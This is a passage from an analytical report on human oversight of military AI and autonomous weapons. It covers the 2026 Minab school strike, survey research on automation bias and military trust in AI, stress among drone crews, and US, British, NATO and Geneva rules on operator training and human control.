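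NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite imagery, which did not show the school. Imagery of that age would date from 2019, when the pitch and markings were already there. Either the staff used older or poorer images than the report suggests, or they looked at signs of a school and did not recognise them. A newer photograph would solve the first problem, while the second calls for better training or a second reader.

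The military had several chances to catch the mistake. In 2019, for example, intelligence analysts noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Someone reviewing the target in 2026 could therefore check the official record carefully and not find the correction.

Shortly before the war, analysts were updating the records but did not finish, and they gave priority to mobile and more threatening targets, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. This order made sense for protecting American forces, since missile launchers, unlike buildings, can move, but it relied on buildings keeping the same purpose.

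The targeting platform warned its users that some records needed rechecking. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes anyway, three sources told CNN. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. More training for the analysts would not have fixed this. When a commander has already decided to proceed, someone else needs the authority to remove a target from the list. The Navy's job standards leave unclear whether its robotics specialists have that authority.

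Staff responsible for protecting civilians could have made another check. The Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of posts, according to Straight Arrow News. Officials told Bloomberg that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require such a review.

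Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. Some of them may be defending their own work, but the claim is plausible for Minab, where evidence of a school was public. Albergotti (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Iranian business listings included the school.

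Albergotti's military sources said that reviewers do a last check of targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a detailed software comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for the Minab strike. The safeguards remaining at launch were weak because a missile crew works from the target data it receives and a Tomahawk cannot distinguish a school from a barracks.

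The missile was not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions. People had selected the target, lawyers normally examine target lists, and commanders had approved the strike. The department's assurance that a human is "always in the loop" could therefore be true of Minab, but human involvement did not protect the children in the school.

### What part the software played

Early accounts of the strike mostly did not blame AI. Klare quotes officials who told The New York Times in March that "human error in wartime" was a more likely cause than new technology. Albergotti blamed the people who compile target lists over many years, and thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. He also argued that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. Later reports of warnings in the platform weaken that last point, since at least the senior commanders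 had a reason to doubt the target.

Bloomberg's investigation attributed the failure partly to the software. Officials said that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. The company later added functions that re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven had lacked checks that some users had counted on.

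If the officials are right, automation bias contributed to an error of omission. The error began with human record-keeping, and reliance on Maven could have kept people from catching it. In that case, the March accounts and the September one could both be largely correct.

However, the officials spoke only of "some" personnel and did not establish that these people handled the school's record. Officers who ignored a warning may also benefit from blaming software, just as Palantir benefits from blaming old data. NDTV's headline, which attributes the strike to an AI "kill chain", goes further than this evidence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* is more careful and notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

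Defense One argues that Maven moved targets along faster than people could validate them. That explanation is reasonable, but Defense One infers it from the failure to catch the mistake. The same failure could have happened without Maven if commanders had demanded a long list of targets at short notice. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. This seems the most useful lesson for training. A course should tell people what the software does not check and have them work through a case in which it does not flag a bad record.

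More automation might also have helped. In a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June, targeting experts suggested that software could compare proposed targets with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. Such a check might well have found the school. But the platform had already produced warnings about old data, and another alert would have saved the school only if a commander had stopped to read it.

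### Failures that stay out of sight

Commanders who were still striking Iran may have learned little from Minab. Cohen's sources said that Central Command restricted what investigators heard in interviews to a handful of officers, although it could have helped those commanders avoid similar mistakes. By early July, the command had not ordered the third stage of its normal damage assessment, in which analysts study all the relevant intelligence. An American official told CNN that the special investigation was meant to replace that stage and that the two could not run together, but one of Cohen's sources disagreed.

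An independent officer submitted the investigation's findings in April. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final version to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though its finding does not bind any court.

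Reporters could reconstruct much of what happened at Minab because a school leaves public evidence, including years of satellite images and families who know who was inside. When a drone wrongly destroys a truck on a front line, much less evidence remains. Terminal guidance reduces it further because the video usually ends when the link is lost, leaving the crew with no record of the seconds when software controlled the drone.

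Dividing one school by 13,000 targets therefore does not give an error rate. Klare notes that the White House said all the targets were legitimate, while news organisations reported destroyed civilian buildings. As with the accident reports, even a complete list of wrongly hit buildings would not show how often a reviewer noticed a bad target and removed it.

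## Surveys: who trusts a machine's judgement

Some staff who used Maven during the Iran war reportedly expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but nobody has counted how many. Surveys can measure how common such beliefs are, which a few interviews after a disaster cannot. Surveys are better at showing what people expect of a machine than how they would treat it on a long night watch, because a wrong answer has no consequences for the respondent.

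### A little knowledge of AI

The largest study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), combined a survey with a test. It recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, South Korea, Japan, Australia and the United States. The samples represented all adults in seven of the countries, but only urban adults in China and Russia.

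The participants did the aircraft task that West Point cadets later repeated. They identified a plane as friendly or hostile, and could usually change their answer after an AI system or a human analyst gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random. Before the ten timed rounds, they did five untimed practice rounds and learned immediately after each one whether they were right. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, little better than guessing.

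Horowitz and Kahn also gave each person a score for background in AI. Experience, such as programming or using AI applications, made up two-fifths of the score. Familiarity, meaning how much the person had heard about AI from friends or the news, made up another two-fifths. Knowledge made up the last fifth and was measured with two quiz questions. Only 25 of 9,016 people got both right. The table shows the researchers' model predictions of how often people would change their answer after advice from AI.

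| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, people with no background in AI are wary of it, people with some background trust it too readily, and people with extensive background know when to check it.

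The differences between these rates are larger than they look, because an adviser who is right half the time, at random, will disagree with anyone in about half of the rounds. If people change their answer only after a disagreement, rates of 25%, 20% and 16% mean that they gave way in about 50%, 40% and 32% of disagreements.

The evidence about experts is weaker. The published coefficients give the 16% figure only at a combined score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 they give about 19%, almost the same as for people with the least background. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that reliance rises and then falls, but not that experts rely on AI less than complete beginners do.

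If the pattern carries over to training, a short course could make sailors rely on a machine more than they would with no course. A sailor who is wary of image recognition might spend a few days learning what it can do and leave trusting it without knowing where it fails. Familiarity from hearing about AI was associated with the largest rise in reliance, so a course of demonstrations and success stories may be the riskiest kind. But the study didn't test a course. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one moment, and those who follow news about AI may have liked the technology to begin with. The plant experiment described earlier, in which people who saw a computer fail during training checked it more, is better evidence about the effects of training.

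A person who changes an answer to follow a machine's advice may be right to do so, so the change alone doesn't show that they rely on the machine too much. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at whether people's changes corrected a mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among people who had done badly when practising, the share of these changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. People who knew more about AI seem to have been better at judging when to follow the machine's advice.

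Skill at the task itself mattered at least as much. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who identified none correctly. Teaching sailors to recognise vessels by eye may therefore protect them from bad advice as effectively as a lesson on AI would.

The study is much less informative about soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect trained personnel to do this task differently from the public, but in the later West Point experiment, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable members of the public. On the curve fitted to the public, reliance peaks at a background score of about 0.42. The cadets averaged 0.41, against 0.25 for the comparison group, so they should have been among the most deferential. The two studies weighted the score differently, so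 this comparison is rough, but the public's curve does not seem to predict how cadets behave.

### What senior officers want from a machine

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, has run the most detailed surveys of American officers. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The services draw their future generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a war against a major power and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko varied nine features of the technology at random, which let him estimate the effect of each separately. The table gives the main effects on a scale from 0 to 100.

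| Change in the description | Change in trust, in points |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −31 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −9 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +9 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +7 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +5 |

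Expected harm to civilians mattered most. The survey's descriptions ranged from almost no deaths to very many, and a narrower range would probably have produced a smaller effect. Officers also weighed civilians against their own troops. One distrusted any system that could kill one or two thousand civilians to save a couple of soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many Americans.

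The officers trusted a machine most when a human shared control of it. They trusted it less when it was fully autonomous, particularly for strikes, and also when people operated it manually. This somewhat supports the supervisor's job, since these officers appear to value having both the person and the software.

Even for full autonomy, trust averaged 59 out of 100, where 50 is neutral. It fell to 47 for the highest number of civilian deaths. Lushenko discusses the same survey in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* and concludes that officers do not trust AI automatically, which is fair, although their typical answer was mild trust.

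Rules also affected trust, although officers trusted American regulation about as much as international regulation. Those who thought Congress should approve military AI tended to trust it more, though this result was statistically weak. Lushenko suggests that political approval may shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If so, some of the extra trust has little to do with how well the machine works, and a commander who feels protected may check it less.

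Nearly 100 officers took part, and Lushenko describes them as a convenience sample that does not represent the Army or the Navy. He presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but he asked about a technology that Army forces use in battle. The answers therefore seem more informative about commanders who would order the use of supervised weapons. They are weak evidence about enlisted operators, who have less choice about which machine to use.

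A commander's distrust may not keep a machine out of use either. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, called it a serious problem that officers can approve machines they do not trust. An operator ordered to use such a machine might reasonably assume that the commander trusts it.

Trust also depends on who bears the risk. According to the Modern War Institute article, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported in 2017 that soldiers who coordinate air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators were prominent among those who disputed the finding. They may have known the aircraft better or been defending their own work.

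### Trainees who will work with the machines

Lushenko repeated his survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI-enabled technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This is worrying because a less accurate machine picks the wrong target more often, so its operator needs to be more sceptical.

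Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow studied cadets' views in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). According to Kahn and colleagues, this line of work shows that military respondents trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding" of how forces should use and oversee it. The two results are compatible, since a cadet can be enthusiastic about a machine and still want a person to oversee it.

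Australian trainees were more reluctant. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Galliott and Wyatt, draws on a 2019 survey of officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy. *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with*, in the Canberra Times, reports that 800 trainees said whether they would deploy in a team with robots on a combat mission, and that most were "unwilling" or "somewhat unwilling" when the robot could think and act most independently.

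The two surveys differ too much to show that Australians are warier than Americans. The Australian respondents had to imagine being in combat beside the robot, where its errors could kill them, while Lushenko asked about trust in a technology in the abstract. The Australian survey also predates ChatGPT and the full-scale war in Ukraine, so attitudes may have changed. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025), in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, still consider these cadets' views especially important because theirs will be the first generation to deploy autonomous systems routinely.

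Galliott and Wyatt also asked trainees about possible design features, including a way to confirm that a robot had understood a command and a way to see how confident it was in a decision. A drone boat could provide both. For example, its display could repeat the patrol area and permitted targets back to the sailor before launch, which would catch some mistakes that the sailor would otherwise miss, whether or not they trusted the boat.

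### When attitudes and behaviour disagree

The West Point study is especially useful because participants stated their views and then did something that could contradict those views. Kahn and colleagues measured net agreement, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about AI | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
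| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| It is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The cadets doubted the AI's accuracy and, consistent with this, followed its wrong advice less often than the public did. Yet overall trust scores were almost the same, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public, even though the public changed their answers nearly twice as often. In the study's statistical model, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. A general questionnaire about trust would therefore be a poor way to choose or certify people to supervise armed boats.

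Some of the public's stated views contradicted their behaviour. They leaned towards calling AI sinister, yet deferred to it when it was wrong more readily than the cadets did. In the full nine-country sample, 46% agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, but participants changed their answers most often in response to a well-tested human analyst.

Cadets may be more careful in practice than their stated views imply. The cadets in Lushenko's study were comparatively tolerant of inaccurate machines. Those at West Point deferred about half as often to an adviser still in testing as to one described as extensively tested. The two groups answered different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

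Commanders, by contrast, may be less cautious in practice than officers' survey answers suggest. The war college officers lost trust in a machine when they read that it would kill many civilians, but before the strike on the school in Minab, senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that some target records needed rechecking. Officers taking a survey know the number of deaths in advance, whereas a commander with a list of buildings does not know which one is a school. Concern for civilians therefore helps only if it leads the commander to check.

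### Stress among drone crews

Surveys have examined operators' health as well as their trust in machines. Most of the health surveys cover US Air Force crews who fly large drones by remote control, and these crews have reported exhaustion for years. About 1,100 Air Force pilots flew drones in 2011, and almost 30% of those surveyed had burnout, according to WRVO's *High Levels Of 'Burnout' In U.S. Drone Pilots* (2011).

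The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field* describes several causes. Crews work long hours on shifts that disrupt their sleep, some colleagues regard them as inferior to pilots of crewed aircraft, and they may go home to their families almost immediately after a strike. Lost sleep matters for control even when performance looks normal. In the Navy's sonar experiment, tired specialists found as many targets as before but became worse at judging whether they were right.

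Estimates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among drone operators vary widely. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) cites a study in which 4.3% of Air Force drone operators reported moderate to severe symptoms, lower than the 10–18% among troops returning from deployment but higher than the rate of under 1% in military records. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* puts the rate among drone operators equal to or above that of some combat troops, and cites a study of US Army operators in which 8.2% developed PTSD within 24 months.

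The figures probably differ partly because they measure different things. A questionnaire records symptoms at one moment, the Army study counted cases over two years, and medical records include only people who came forward and received a diagnosis. Severe symptoms are not the same as a diagnosis, but the gap between 4.3% and under 1% suggests that a commander who relies on medical records may miss most of the operators who are struggling.

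Researchers also study moral injury, the lasting distress of having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's values. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 370 people who work with remotely piloted aircraft. Moral injury was linked especially strongly to events involving non-combatants and to events for which people felt responsible. People with supportive leaders reported feeling less betrayed.

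The evidence that support protects people from the effects of particular events is weaker. Colon Rivera and colleagues ran 128 analyses, of which about six would show such an effect by chance. They found two to three times that many, and some of the patterns were unexpected. Each person was also surveyed only once. The researchers note that people with the most distressing experiences may be more likely to leave, so a survey of those who remain could understate the harm.

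The link with responsibility is a problem for armed forces that want accountable operators. In the flight simulator experiment, pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the same feeling may make a mistake much harder to live with. A sailor who approved an attack on a mislabelled fishing boat would feel responsible for harming non-combatants, even if the commander had chosen the area and the developer had written the faulty software. Leaders who explain honestly who made which decision could spare the operator some undeserved guilt without making the job seem less serious.

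These findings may not fully apply to drone boats. A Reaper crew can watch a person before a strike and see the body afterwards, whereas many boat patrols will involve no violence, and boredom may be the more common problem. No published survey appears to cover stress among Robotics Warfare Specialists. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 orders a study of PTSD, moral injury, depression and burnout, but SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* describes the study as covering people who work with remotely piloted aircraft, not boats.

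## Rules and treaty texts: what states require of operators

Governments write rules partly so that control of a weapon does not depend on who is on watch, since some people trust machines more readily than others. The rules work only if someone can tell when an operator fails to meet them. The United States requires its military services to train the operators of weapons with autonomous functions, and diplomats in Geneva have spent years discussing a similar requirement for every country.

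### The American directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires each service secretary and the head of US Special Operations Command to certify that their operators have trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. The training must enable operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The Navy's job standards for Robotics Warfare Specialists don't include the law of war, so if the Navy has these sailors operate an armed boat, it will have to cover that law elsewhere in their training.

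The services must also review their training periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. This clause best fits the research on supervision. A course of demonstrations in which the machine never failed would be hard to reconcile with the clause. But the directive does not define "periodically", and a review every three years would be of little use for software that changes every month.

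The directive requires clear procedures for operators to switch a system's functions on and off. A sailor with doubts about a target should therefore have a way to stop the weapon, but the directive does not specify whether a junior sailor may use it without permission.

Lawyers must review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that a service intends to buy or modify, and check that it is consistent with domestic and international law. They review the weapon rather than its crew. They might approve a boat on the assumption that its operator will examine each target. That assumption could fail when the operator has six boats to supervise on a busy watch.

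For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must also verify before fielding that the training and the interface have been shown to work, and that operators and commanders use the training. This is a stronger safeguard than certification because the officials come from outside the service that wants the weapon. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, although they depend on an operator to choose every target. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. The service must still train and certify its operators under a waiver, but the three officials no longer have to verify that the training works.

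The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, such as a boat that only carries cameras, or to munitions that an operator guides by hand. An attack drone that a Marine steers all the way to its target seems to be exempt, but the same drone with terminal guidance would probably be covered. A software update could therefore bring a crew under the directive even if the crew sees no change.

The directive does not set training hours, a pass mark, a minimum time to decide or a maximum number of machines per operator, though it does order officials to establish minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the machines. There is good reason not to set the same figures for all operators, since the directive covers both a gun that fires within seconds and a boat that patrols for days. But the department could have told each service to set figures for each weapon's operators, much as it plans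 to do for the machines.

### What changed in Washington in 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text anticipates AI that starts actions while people monitor it. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a chapter on the future warns that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for caution about relying on AI without human oversight and for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

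The doctrine's chapter about the future does not order the removal of people from current operations. Asked about the doctrine, the Pentagon said that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This is hard to reconcile with Phalanx, which does both in automatic mode, unless the department does not count the gun's software as AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because the doctrine is unclassified but unpublished, and the only version available to the public dates from 2018.

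In a memorandum of 5 June, President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days to reflect what AI can now do. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the instruction that AI systems should "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This protects commanders from a machine that acts without permission, but it helps a junior sailor who doubts a target less, because such a system would presumably carry out an attack the commander has approved.

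The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new directive appears to have been made public by early December.

The Pentagon refused Anthropic's request for contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on being free to use the technology for any lawful purpose. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, reports that the Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. Depending on how the contract is worded, the Pentagon might be able to loosen the contract's limit by rewriting its own policy.

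Congress could make the requirements harder to change. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what it would require of these weapons:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
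- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- compliance with international law and the rules of engagement

The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but these requirements make it more specific than the directive's glossary does. The records would be especially useful after an accident. Investigators of the Gettysburg incident have published nothing about how the ship's software labelled the two jets, and a drone that loses its link may leave no video. Manual control is a less dependable safeguard because it needs a working link and an operator who has kept up the skill of steering by hand, which Bainbridge expected automation to erode.

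The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Accident reports rarely include the times a crew caught the machine's mistake, so a good collection of near misses would help show how often operators succeed. Crews might not report them, though, because a near miss can look bad on a sailor's record.

Writing the Pentagon's review process into law would stop a future defense secretary from dropping it with a memo. The committee's draft had support from both parties, and its language on autonomous weapons came largely from a Democratic bill that the Republican majority accepted. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It does not bind anyone unless both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it. Even then, much would depend on the Pentagon's testing office, which would check that the weapons work as expected.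 The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Britain and NATO

Britain opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". "Involvement" is broader than "control" because it includes, for example, an engineer who set a boat's software two years ago. The government says that the level of control will vary with the system, but that people must be able to exercise judgement over its outcomes. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's internal directive on dependable AI, is part of the same effort to make military AI responsible.

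Boardman and McNeish, two scientists at the ministry's research laboratory, quote this policy in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper on how to put it into practice. They draw on work by a NATO team that divided human control into six parts. They stress that each part is a matter of degree, and they give no minimum for any. The right-hand column below suggests how a navy could test each part on the six-boat patrol.

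| Part of human control | A test a navy could run |
|---|---|
| Freedom to choose | Can the sailor refuse a target without a superior's permission? |
| Ability to change what the system does | How many seconds pass between an abort command and the boat's response? |
| Time to decide | How long does the sailor have between an alert and the last moment to stop the shot? |
| Understanding of the situation | Can the sailor check a contact with a second, independent sensor? |
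| Understanding of the system | How many planted software errors does the sailor catch? |
| Ability to predict the system's behaviour | Can the sailor say beforehand what the boat will do if its link drops? |

A sailor could do well on five of these and still lack control, for example by understanding the boat perfectly but having only two seconds to act. Boardman and McNeish call it "nominal human control" when an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, without giving them the time, understanding or power to affect the result.

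They also accept that people sometimes cannot watch a machine in real time and have to rely on limits set beforehand. This calls for training that covers much more than operating the console. Boardman and McNeish want everyone involved in deploying and using AI to learn its limits, and they want organisations to give people a way to report mistakes and losses of control.

NATO's research organisation published a longer study of meaningful human control in January 2026. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026) reports that the study presents 17 approaches, including better technical design and training for whole organisations. The researchers concluded that control comes from people, machines and institutions together and needs attention throughout a system's life. This fits the accident investigations, which found that displays, orders and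 team habits all contributed. The study is not binding on NATO's members.

### What the Geneva drafts ask for

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has mentioned operator training for years. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group concluded in its 2023 report that states should limit the types of target these weapons attack and the duration and scope of their operations, and that operators need adequate training.

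The GGE on LAWS's more detailed draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would require states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life. States would also have to make sure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, by testing it in realistic simulations and by giving operators and their chain of command suitable guidance, training and instructions. Including the chain of command is an improvement on the 2023 conclusion, because a well-trained sailor cannot make up for a commander who sends the boats into a fishing ground.

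At consultations in January 2026, some participants pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously. They proposed that changes to a system should lead to new training, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks. This would address a weakness of one-time certificates, because a sailor who qualified on last year's software may know nothing about the errors its replacement makes. Retraining after every minor update would take crews away from their boats, though, so a workable rule would need to define which changes are large enough to require it.

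A later draft included assurances that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission, and that someone could deactivate the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep both points and to put the word "human" before "judgment" as well as "control". The chair later told a United Nations (2026) meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The official presiding over that meeting said the group had agreed on elements of an instrument without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. In its account of the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

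States can also read the same text differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegation said the final report should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. That reading is sensible because a crew can control a weapon through limits set before launch, but it becomes a problem if a state drops constant control without setting those limits.

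### Why the United States rejects a fixed standard

American delegates have long opposed the phrase "human control". In March 2026 they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute article. They argue that the law of war already requires human judgement when commanders distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions. They also say a fixed standard would hold back American forces against enemies who ignored it, and that commanders, operators and the people who approve weapons remain accountable without one.

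The objection to a single threshold is persuasive, because a ship's defence against incoming drones may leave no time for deliberation, while a munition circling over a city might need close supervision. A treaty could still require each state to set and publish a standard for each type of weapon. The UN expert group accepted years ago that control need not be manual, so the fear that a control requirement would force operators to steer everything by hand is exaggerated.

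"Good faith" would be a weak standard for operators. A sailor who honestly believes the software when it labels a trawler hostile is acting in good faith, as were most of the people who followed wrong advice in the experiments. "Care" could be a stronger standard if it required the sailor to check the radar and the identification signal before approving the target.

The flexible American standard has a further problem, according to the article. Reports from Gaza described people approving targets from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, after about 20 seconds each, with an error rate of about 10%. At that pace, one person could approve 180 targets in an hour, and about 18 of them would be wrong. Israeli systems and rules differ from American ones, as the article acknowledges, but a requirement for "appropriate" judgement does not make clear whether 20 seconds is enough.

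### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. They decide by consensus, so one state can block the rest. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the proposed mandate shrank. He favours a treaty, but the wording changes he records support his account.

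| Stage | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

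States adopted a mandate along the lines of the last version. An expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The mandate does permit one, but any party that opposed binding rules this year can block them again at the end of the process.

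Løvold reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, which explains the delegation's behaviour but does not explain Moscow's reasons. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles and says they did not want the future instrument to be binding.

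More than 100 states had pressed for new law, arguing that autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges. A group of seven (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led a push to finish a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count of 98 halfway through the conference. The figures may differ because they were taken on different days or counted differently, but supporters were a large majority on either count.

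The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty because it sees autonomous weapons being used more and believes AI systems can act beyond the control of those who build, test or use them. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed limiting the permitted weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as a tank or warship, rather than a civilian building that soldiers are using.

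These proposals would make safety depend less on a tired sailor's judgement than a training requirement does, because the weapon would be barred from attacking people or civilian types of object. They would not be enough in the six-boat example, where the software has misclassified the fishing vessel.

The outcome makes a new international minimum for operator training unlikely before late 2028. States that want a treaty sooner can negotiate one outside the convention, and 163 of them have backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, according to A News. A treaty without the United States, Russia or Israel would not bind their forces, but it could still influence them indirectly, for instance if allies refused to operate weapons whose crews did not meet its standard.

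### Whether an operator could fail the standard

Each of these texts requires something of the people who use a weapon, but indicates how much only with an adjective or a similar phrase.

| Text | What people must have or do | How much |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Human judgment over the use of force | "Appropriate levels" |
| Geneva expert group, 2023 | Training for operators | "Adequate" |
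| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Guidance, training and instructions | "Appropriate" |
| US proposal, March 2026 | Human judgement and care | "Good faith" |
| British policy | Human involvement | "Meaningful and context-appropriate" |
| NATO researchers' working description | Time to make informed choices | "Sufficient" |

None of these passages specifies an amount of training, so an armed force could comply with a two-day course or a two-year one. This wording allows states that disagree about the amount to sign, and it lets commanders adapt the requirements to unusual missions. But an inspector would struggle to prove a violation.

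In September, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered lawyers to review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026). The memo also states that delivering a system is a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which requires the right people and training. As reported, the memo sets a deadline for legal review but no numerical requirement for training. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reissued the memo in November.

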